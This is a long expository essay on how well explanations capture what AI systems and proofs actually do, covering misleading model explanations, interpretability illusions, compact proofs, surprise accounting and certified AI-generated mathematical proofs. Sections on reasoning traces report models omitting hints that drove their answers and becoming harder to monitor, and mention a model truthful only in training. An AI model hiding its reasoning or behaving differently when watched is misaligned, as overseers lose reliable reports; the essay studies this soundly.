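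The score is misleading because it counts every case equally. Suppose a second account is cruder in most respects and agrees with the system only 99% of the time, but does include that the system ignores kidney function when the laboratory used an older unit. If that caused the overdoses, the second account is far more useful than the first despite having ten times as many errors, because its 10,000 errors are all about harmless prescriptions and it is right about the 100 harmful ones.

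The first rule still has one good use, which is to narrow down the prescriptions to review. Someone who runs both the rule and the system can review only the 1,000 prescriptions on which they disagree. One in ten of those is an overdose, compared with one in 10,000 of all prescriptions. But this works only for prescriptions that somebody has already run through the system.

### An explanation that left out race and gender

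An account can also match a system's decisions but be wrong about the reasons for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how much this can matter to readers. They asked 47 law students what a program should consider when predicting whether defendants on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a program that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

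They also generated three explanations of the program, each a short set of if-then rules that nearly always gave the same prediction as the program. They showed 41 of the students either the program's real rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the program enough to use it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the program | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
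| The program's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and criminal record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with criminal record only | 98.2% | 88% |

There were only about ten students in each group, but the differences are very large. An explanation can leave out race and still match a program's predictions because other facts, such as a person's postcode, are partly correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when it matches the predictions perfectly. For example, suppose two measurements are always equal in one setting, and the program uses the first while the explanation mentions only the second. Their predictions will match until someone uses the program in a setting where the measurements differ.

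These explanations were designed to mislead. But a system usually has many explanations that fit about equally well, and a developer who picks the one readers like best will tend to pick one that leaves out what those readers would object to. Letting readers ask their own questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the program, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

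### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers who study the inside of a model face a similar problem. They often record the long lists of numbers that a network computes, keep only the few directions in which the lists vary most, and study those. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original.

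Friedman and colleagues trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of brackets such as ([]){}. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, and the network had to predict which type closes next, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers then simplified the lists of numbers the network uses for this search, keeping as few as four directions.

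The simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On new patterns, it often gave different answers while the original was still nearly perfect, so anyone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

A different simplification put all the network's attention on one earlier bracket instead of spreading it over several. This one erred in the other direction. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original network was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so an overseer who trusted the simplified version would have overestimated the original. The team found similar gaps in larger code-completion models, especially for predictions that depend on one precise feature of the text.

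*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how a simplified account can leave out something a model has learned. A small network had learned to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still recognised the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions. Because the method keeps whatever varies most, it could miss a rare but dangerous behaviour that contributes very little variation.

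### Predicting what a model will do

A *simulatability* test measures how well people or other models can predict a system's behaviour on new inputs after reading an explanation of it. This is like asking readers of a proof what would change if one of its premises changed.

Like the test for proofs, a test of whether an explanation helps people predict a system's outputs needs a comparison group without the explanation, because people can often guess what a good system will do by working out the right answer. If they predict 80% of its outputs correctly without an explanation and 86% with one, the explanation has reduced their errors from 20 to 14 per hundred predictions.

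The choice of inputs matters even more. Someone who had read the pharmacy rule would correctly predict 99.9% of the system's decisions if tested on random prescriptions, but none if tested only on the 100 overdoses. Similarly, a careful reader of Lakkaraju and Bastani's most trusted explanation could predict 98.2% of the program's decisions without learning that it used race.

A better test changes one fact at a time. The examiner takes a real defendant's record, alters only the race, and asks a reader of the explanation whether the program's prediction will change. Someone relying on the misleading explanation has to answer no every time. But the examiner has to think of altering the relevant fact, and is less likely to think of the unit of a laboratory result than of race.

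Lakkaraju and Bastani also cite a 2018 finding that people predict less accurately from longer explanations. Adding detail to an account can therefore make it more accurate but less useful to a person. An AI model might predict more accurately than a person from a long account, so its score isn't a safe substitute for a human reader's.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

Language models can also describe how they reached an answer, either afterwards or in a reasoning trace written before the answer. The *faithfulness* of such an account is how closely it matches what the model did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes models' self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without special access to the process that produced the answer. Asking for an explanation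 can also change the answer. Models tend to agree with their users, which makes an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

Researchers can measure how often written reasoning omits what drove an answer by planting the cause themselves. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so most of the written reasoning omitted something that had changed the answer. Both models are now old, and a planted hint is an unusual kind of cause.

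Faithfulness is harder to test when researchers haven't planted the cause of a model's answer. One common method is to delete the words an explanation treats as important and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may give the same answer anyway, for instance by labelling a review positive after every positive word has been deleted. It may also change its answer because of something trivial, such as a missing comma, or give two different answers to the same question. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was faithful.

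Models can also be wrong about why their actions work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models tuned compilers and the settings for training other models. When measurements revealed little about the underlying causes, the models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When measurements revealed more, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the actions succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both conditions. With only two conditions, the combined difference of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91.

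Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people evaluate a model's explanation as an argument rather than treat it as a report of the model's reasoning. That makes sense for a doctor who can check the argument by examining the patient, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to know whether the model will behave the same way next month.

A reasoning trace is better evidence when the model couldn't have solved the problem without writing it. Some of the reasoning that solved the problem must then be in the trace, even if the trace describes it badly. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

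OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the change to ordinary progress. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing anything down, and some design changes also improve this ability. The study used this ability as an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor. It predicts that monitoring models through their written reasoning will become harder as they become more capable.

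According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI said that the released model GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was unintentional. A trace from such a model might contain no false statements and still leave out most of the reasoning. People who saw traces accepted more right answers, as reported earlier, but this benefit requires the model to write a trace.

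### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithms a network has learned by studying its internal calculations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It has *behavioural* faithfulness if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

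For example, a program might add up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. Someone who describes it as multiplying n by n + 1 and halving the result will predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the program computes them. For n = 4, the program computes 1, 3, 6 and 10, whereas the description implies 20 and then 10. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to know why the program slows down when n is large.

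Researchers can make this comparison directly for a neural network because they can read every intermediate number exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the values implied by an explanation match the network's own values at each layer, over a chosen range of inputs. An explanation that cited a defendant's criminal record when the program was using race would fail this test, even if its predictions always matched the program's.

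The definition applies only to the chosen range of inputs, so an overseer could have an explanation that is faithful on familiar bracket patterns but not on new ones. It also assumes that there is something intelligible to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that when networks learn algorithms that work on new data, people can understand those algorithms. They think mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it.

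### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs are meant to measure what an explanation misses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The team worked out how one of the networks finds the largest number in its input, and confirmed that the others work the same way. The network gives each number a weight about 3.4 times that of the number one below it, then mostly copies the number with the most weight. If the input is 3, 22, 7, 20, the number 22 gets roughly 92% of the total weight, about twelve times as much as 20, so the network outputs 22.

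One way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input. For lists of four numbers, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, and Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that running them all takes about a minute. For lists of twenty numbers, it would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4 did.

A proof that uses the explanation can skip most of the inputs. One proof relies on the network's output being a weighted mixture. Suppose the network outputs 22 for every arrangement of 22, 20 and 3 that ends in 20, and for every arrangement of 22, 20 and 7 that ends in 20. Then it must also output 22 for 3, 22, 7, 20. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

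Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the weights depend almost entirely on the size of the numbers. The table gives averages over all 151 networks.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | At least 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | At least 70.2% |
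| The same, without one refinement | About 2 million | At least 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The proved figure falls because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't cover. For proofs of a given length, the gap between 99.92% and the proved figure measures what the explanation leaves out. The proofs in the last two rows are about equally long, but one gives a tighter bound because it uses the fact that some of the network's internal quantities hardly vary. Better understanding of the network therefore gives a tighter bound, or the same bound from a shorter proof.

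A compact proof is a certificate that measures the quality of an explanation, regardless of how convincing a reader finds it. Gross sees this as an advantage when an AI system writes the explanations, because sounding convincing won't make a proof shorter or a bound tighter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations that researchers have found by other means.

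The specification is still a problem. The pharmacy system makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, so a proof of that figure would be valid despite all 100 overdoses. Filan raised this objection, and Gross replied that the same kind of proof can weight dangerous inputs more heavily or bound the number of failures, though the bound might be much weaker. Someone would also have to define "dangerous" precisely.

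### Small errors without a pattern

The main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A network contains many small leftover quantities that seem to do nothing. Suppose 100 of them each add or subtract 1, with no pattern. Their total will usually be within 20 of zero. But a proof that uses only the size of each one has to allow for a total as far as 100 from zero, in case they all have the same sign.

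The worst-case error grows with each step in a network, because one part's errors feed into the next. Gross and colleagues tried replacing several parts of their network with simple approximations, each with a small error. The combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They could have calculated the real error by multiplying everything out, but the approximations were meant to avoid that work.

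Gross hasn't found a fundamental barrier to proofs about larger networks. He told Filan about projects that retrain networks to remove the useless noise. Numbers that matter for one task and act as noise in another are harder to deal with, because nobody can just delete them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross's project, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has seen any sign of a pattern that would make the share different.

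### Counting what remains surprising

ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which gives a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For π, the guess is that each digit appears a tenth of the time. If someone later finds a pattern, the guess changes. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the proved bounds. Unlike a proved bound, though, an estimate can be too high.

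To compare heuristic explanations, ARC counts how much surprise they leave, in *bits*. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total for an explanation is

surprise of the explanation + surprise of the facts given the explanation.

The first part counts the coincidences assumed in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the facts still are given that explanation.

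ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. A two-input version is easy to follow. The top half computes A AND B, the bottom half computes its exact opposite, (NOT A) OR (NOT B), and a final OR gate combines them. If A and B are both true, the top half is true. Otherwise at least one of them is false, and the bottom half is true, so the circuit always outputs TRUE.

ARC's version has eight inputs, and its two halves are opposites in the same way. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, which is very surprising to someone who hasn't noticed the pattern.

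| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUE outputs in a row have a surprise of 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The fact that the gate is an OR adds 1 bit to the total. Including the NOT gates in the explanation hardly lowers the total, but they are needed for the last step, which accounts for every output.

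By the same count, a full explanation of a circuit with n inputs takes 3n − 1 bits, compared with 2ⁿ bits for listing its outputs with no explanation. With two inputs, the explanation takes 5 bits and the list takes 4, so the list is better. The explanation becomes worthwhile as the circuit grows. With four inputs, it takes 11 bits and the list takes 16.

In the pharmacy example, surprise accounting would reward finding the cause of the overdoses. Treating the simple rule's 1,000 errors as random leaves about 11,400 bits of surprise. Adding the exception about the older laboratory unit removes 100 errors and lowers the surprise to about 10,400 bits. Stating the exception takes far fewer bits than the 1,000 it saves, whereas the agreement score rises only from 99.9% to 99.91%. But if the overdoses had no common cause, no short exception could describe them, and they would count the same as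 any other errors.

The count also depends on what someone regards as a coincidence. ARC counts each matching pair of gates separately. Someone who finds it natural for one half of a circuit to be the opposite of the other might count the whole pattern as one idea and get a much smaller total. Two explanations are comparable only if the same counting method applies to both.

### The state of the work in 2026

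*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have extended compact proofs from networks that find the largest number to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) and related operations, and that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. To try to avoid analysing each network by hand, the paper uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal numbers as combinations of a few recurring features. Gross explained to Filan that treating these features as a complete explanation implicitly assumes that they simply add up. A proof has to measure how far this assumption is from the truth, because the simplified account leaves out interactions between features.

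In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to simplify accounts of a model without leaving anything out. They score an explanation on both faithfulness and complexity, and describe how to rearrange a network into simpler parts that compute exactly the same function. Their theory gives conditions under which a shorter description is also easier for people to understand, but it can't guarantee that a large network has a description short enough to read.

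ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by searching for them, much as training searches for a network's settings. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour was, which the director considers less likely than not. Overall, the director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people so broadly that human research no longer matters.

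If ARC succeeds, an overseer could learn in advance when a model will stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Today's methods are far from this. ARC's director writes that the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems is to run the model and count.

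## Cases from mathematics and software in 2025 and 2026

A proof assistant can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, so an overseer who receives one doesn't have to run a model and count its errors. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems proved many open conjectures, including some of the most famous, and several of the proofs had a certificate before anyone understood them. The time people took to understand them varied widely.

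### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The best-documented case concerns the limits of quantum computers. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, implies that on most strings a quantum computer can't answer it with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

The conjecture itself is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives the example

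f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The *influence* of a variable is the squared change in f when that variable flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that if a polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1, its variance is v, and each term multiplies at most d variables, then some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential unread bit until the remaining bits hardly affect the answer.

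PSI ran its research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) reports that Lean checked the main theorem and a version in the notation of the original conjecture. The certificate covers only the statements about polynomials, not the consequence for quantum computers, which follows from an older pen-and-paper argument.

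Two days after the announcement, Aaronson, one of the two people who had posed the conjecture, believed the proof without having understood it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because other experts had already worked through the argument. Those experts were four researchers at MIT and Stanford who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks and had put PSI in touch with them. Their exposition is dated 10 November, four days after the announcement, so they seem to have taken weeks to understand the proof.

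Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, begin by giving each input x a list of weights, one for each variable. The weights have to be large enough that moving from x to any other input changes the polynomial by no more than the total weight of the variables that differ. For a polynomial of degree d, a total weight of about d² is always enough. They then turn the polynomial into a yes-or-no function by asking whether its value is above some threshold. For a yes-or-no function, the weights at x have to add up to at least 1 on every set of variables that would change the answer if flipped together. The central inequality is

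largest influence ≥ 4AB,

where A is the average of 1/(total weight) over all inputs, with "no" inputs counted as zero, and B is the same average with "yes" inputs counted as zero.

One example is the question "Are x₁ and x₂ both 1?" At the input (1, 1), flipping either variable changes the answer, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 2. At each of the other three inputs, a total of 1 is enough. So A = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 and B = 3/4, which gives 4AB = 3/8. The actual influence of each variable is 1/2. In general, if the weights are small, A and B can't both be tiny unless nearly all inputs have the same answer, so some variable has to matter.

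The exposition also contains information that a test of understanding would ask for. Blanc and colleagues point out that the d² bound is the only step that uses the polynomial's low degree. They explain that the inequality has to use averages because inputs close to the threshold need enormous weights, which would make a version based on the largest weight useless. They also give a counterexample to a conjecture that an earlier proof plan relied on. Anyone could in principle extract all this from the Lean files, but a proof assistant can check the proof without singling it out.

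Blanc and colleagues prove a weaker bound to keep the proof simple. Their version guarantees an influence of about v⁸/d¹², compared with v^(5/2)/d⁶ in Turturean's paper. Ignoring constant factors, with v = 0.1 and d = 10 that is 10⁻²⁰ instead of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹. The simplified account is still a proof, and Blanc and colleagues state exactly what it gives up.

They had told PSI that in the proof "everything is brought together in a rather magical way". This was praise, but Zeitz used almost the same word to complain about the coin calculation. At least one other proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), appeared within the month, so experts may eventually teach a different argument.

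An earlier attempt to prove the same conjecture showed that a proof can look clear and still be wrong. In 2019 two mathematicians posted a 19-page proof they had worked out by hand. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he hadn't studied it carefully but thought it looked "very approachable and clear". The proof was wrong, and the two mathematicians withdrew it.

### Proofs that people had barely begun to understand

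A short certificate doesn't necessarily come with an explanation. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomial formulas stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 someone working with Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample in three dimensions. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief calculation is enough to check it. But Tao remarked that, presented this way, the example looks like a "massive miracle", and he wrote what he called a digestion of it for his own benefit. The calculation had left him like someone who has checked the identity for sums of two squares only by expanding it, and so doesn't see why it holds.

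Larger certificates leave people more to read and understand. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in finite time. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, a polemic against such proofs, that about ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours. The proof is 166 pages long, and its certificate has 616,000 lines of Lean. Shortly after the release, nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages.

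Gamburd compares this with a related result from August by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI assistance and Lean. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Both results grew out of the same line of work by human mathematicians, so the use of AI alone can't account for the difference between them. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem and knew their strategy, while the OpenAI system assembled its strategy on a scale that no person could have supervised.

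In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the results and that some had Lean certificates. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for much of her career, said this one read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that it kept mentioning earlier work without discussing it. Her reaction came within a day, so it is weak evidence of how hard the proof will be to understand.

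The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. The hypothesis states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and the positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge obtained the proof with Anthropic models, and it covers a more general form of the hypothesis. Reading it at ten seconds per line would take about 24 years of full-time work. Nobody will study it that way, and at first mathematicians could rely only on the certificate.

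### Tao on solving and digesting

Tao had anticipated much of this in August. His essay starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it step by step. Someone must verify the solutions so that people know they are right. Someone must also write them up clearly, because a verified proof that nobody can follow is of limited use. Other mathematicians then have to digest the proof and accept it into their own work. The best results belong in textbooks, in their natural generality and with "the right proof rather than the first proof".

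One person's work on a proof used to serve all of these goals, because it was hard to prove a theorem without understanding it. Tao argues that AI separates them. If machines speed up proving and checking but not the later stages, proofs will pile up wherever people have to absorb them. He calls this a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and complains of "proof indigestion".

Tao observes that a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert had volunteered to vouch for many of them. Some of the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to judge them. Tao also reports that AI-written proofs often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on new ones, though this is an expert's impression rather than a measurement. His larger claim about abundance is a prediction, conditional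 on AI systems becoming reasonably good at research, and the 372 results released in October match it.

Tao's most original claim is that a proof can be "too slickly written". When a person writes a proof, the hard parts usually leave traces that show readers where to slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma, an apologetic remark or a change of notation. Software that polishes every part equally removes these traces, and the result is "easy to read and hard to learn from". As evidence, Tao describes how he struggled as a young man with the papers of Jean Bourgain, covered one in frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

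The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI-written proofs. The faster forgetting among e-Proof readers is weak evidence for it. The Bourgain story may also partly reflect survivorship bias, because readers who gave up on difficult papers don't write essays about what they learned from them. An experiment could give two groups of readers the same AI-written proof, add notes marking where the difficulty lies to one group's copies, and test both groups two weeks later.

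### How AI models prove Euclid's propositions

If AI-written proofs are hard to learn from, the structure of the arguments might be a cause, as well as the wording. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for differences between AI and human arguments using Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook that derives 465 propositions from a small set of definitions, postulates and "common notions". They asked three models to prove every proposition using only those foundations and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The models weren't shown Euclid's proofs during the task, though the proofs were very probably in their training data.

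Li and colleagues compared the proofs by dividing the number of citations two proofs share by the number of distinct citations in the pair. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored 0.68 on average, while an Opus proof and the human one, in Thomas Heath's English translation, scored 0.37. An AI judge also sorted the proofs by whether they followed Heath's route, and two human experts checked part of its work. The Opus figures combine its three runs after it had redone the 26 proofs that contained errors.

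| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same citations as Heath | – | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Same route, in more or less detail | – | 68.2% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| Different route | – | 27.2% | 7.3% | 34.6% |
| Citations of definitions, postulates and common notions | 13% | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| Average length in words | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |

The models cite the foundations about three times as often as Heath does, and they also cite propositions from further back. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up", and found that telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer well-established results made almost no difference. They suggest that this approach makes the proofs harder to follow, because readers have to keep track of more steps that depend on each other.

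Part of the difference may arise because the researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Heath's text often leaves postulates and common notions unstated. Most of the AI proofs follow Heath's route, and many of these differ from his only in such details. The high similarity between the Opus proofs is also unsurprising, since they came from the same model, although the paper reports the same overall pattern across different models. The human proofs all came from a single textbook, so the comparison can't show how much two human authors would have differed.

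The study doesn't measure explanatory value, because nobody read the proofs and then took a test. One of its examples shows why the citation figures can't substitute for such a test. Proposition 5.18 is, in effect, that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves it by contradiction from three earlier theorems. Opus proved it directly from the definition of proportion. The two proofs share no citations, so they are as different as the measure allows. Anyone who agrees with Arnauld and Nicole that proofs by contradiction fail to enlighten would prefer Opus's proof.

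### Whether a certified proof is finished

Mathematicians disagree about what should follow from all this, but more about what else a proof is for than about whether to believe the theorem. Tao proposes that a result should stay unpublished unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He writes that "a proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", but he doesn't ask anyone to doubt a certified theorem. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners took a similar view in an open letter in September 2026, writing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted by Li and colleagues). Enayat's *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026) draws on a 1999 argument by the philosopher Yehuda Rav. Rav held that a theorem is only the most visible part of its proof, and that mathematicians go on to use the methods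 and connections inside the proof.

Other people are content with a certificate, at least at first. Aaronson believed the proof of his own conjecture before he understood it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an OpenAI proof about a favourite problem of his is correct, partly because there is supposed to be a Lean version, though he hadn't read the argument. Both experts say why they believe the proofs, and Aaronson, at least, still wants to understand the one he believed. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) describe a bolder position, which they call accelerationist, that machines can produce results first and people can understand them later, as calculus worked for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous.

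The analogy with early calculus is weaker than it looks, because users of calculus had intuitions about why it worked before they had a rigorous proof. Mathematicians now have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without such intuitions, and nothing in the history of calculus shows that these will follow as readily as the rigorous proof did.

Yu and Jia would require every proof to come with shorter versions, each small enough for a particular reader and close enough in meaning to the original. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure closeness of meaning. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, accepts that certificates are trustworthy but worries that universities will conclude they can stop paying people to understand mathematics. He proposes "comprehension residencies", paid posts in which mathematicians analyse important machine-made proofs and must explain them. Neither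 company paid the four experts who did this for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof.

In *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, William Farmer calls for *autoexplanation*, the automatic translation of certified proofs into proofs meant to communicate, which he expects to be hard. For now, he recommends writing definitions and theorems in a formal language but leaving proofs in ordinary prose, and he accepts that this gives less assurance.

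A few projects have started on smaller versions of the task. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) links each part of a written proof to its Lean counterpart, so that readers can see a step worked out on a concrete example or trace what it depends on. In a lab study, an instructor preferred the proof descriptions written by people who used it to those written by people who had a chatbot. The study tested what readers could do afterwards, but only how well they could describe the proof they had just read.

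*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) generates plain-English accounts of certificates about how a system can behave. Any system state that an account mentions must appear in the certificate, so a program can catch some invented details. Omissions are harder to judge, because leaving out some steps of a ten-step path may help the reader, but leaving states out of an argument that a property always holds can invalidate it.

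### A correct proof of an easier problem

With or without an explanation, someone has to check that a certificate is about the right statement. An Erdős problem shows how this can go wrong. Take a list of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7, and likewise for other such lists.

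In November 2025 the company Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version in Lean, and early announcements presented this as the solution of a problem that had been open for almost thirty years. But the formal version counted 1 as a power of each number, which makes the problem easy. List all the powers in order:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, …

If each entry in the list is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, every whole number is a sum of some of the entries. Suppose the next entry is M. For each d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on up to dᵏ⁻¹, where dᵏ is at least M. They add up to (dᵏ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the entries before M add up to at least M − 1, and M meets the condition.

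Without the ones, the list starts 3, 4, 7, so 1 and 2 are out of reach and the argument fails at its first step. Erdős and three co-authors had asked this harder question in 1996, with the extra condition that the numbers have no common factor. Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems now lists the two questions separately. It also notes that when Erdős restated the problem in 1997, he didn't make clear whether 1 should count. No proof assistant could have resolved that ambiguity. Lean certified a true theorem, but only someone who knew the 1996 paper could see that it wasn't the interesting one.

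Turturean's paper quotes the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in its original words and proves a version in the same notation, so readers can easily compare the two. Even a faithful statement can be misread. After the announcement, Aaronson corrected a computer scientist who had told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out only one kind of speedup that experts already doubted.

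The Navier–Stokes theorem is also easy to misread. As Park notes, it allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The official statement of the prize problem permits such a force, but the theorem leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without one.

Errors in the checker are a separate danger. Yu and Jia mention a bug in the proof assistant Coq that briefly let it certify false theorems in the early 2010s. Developers can fix such a bug once for all proofs, whereas someone has to read every new statement.

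### Verified software libraries

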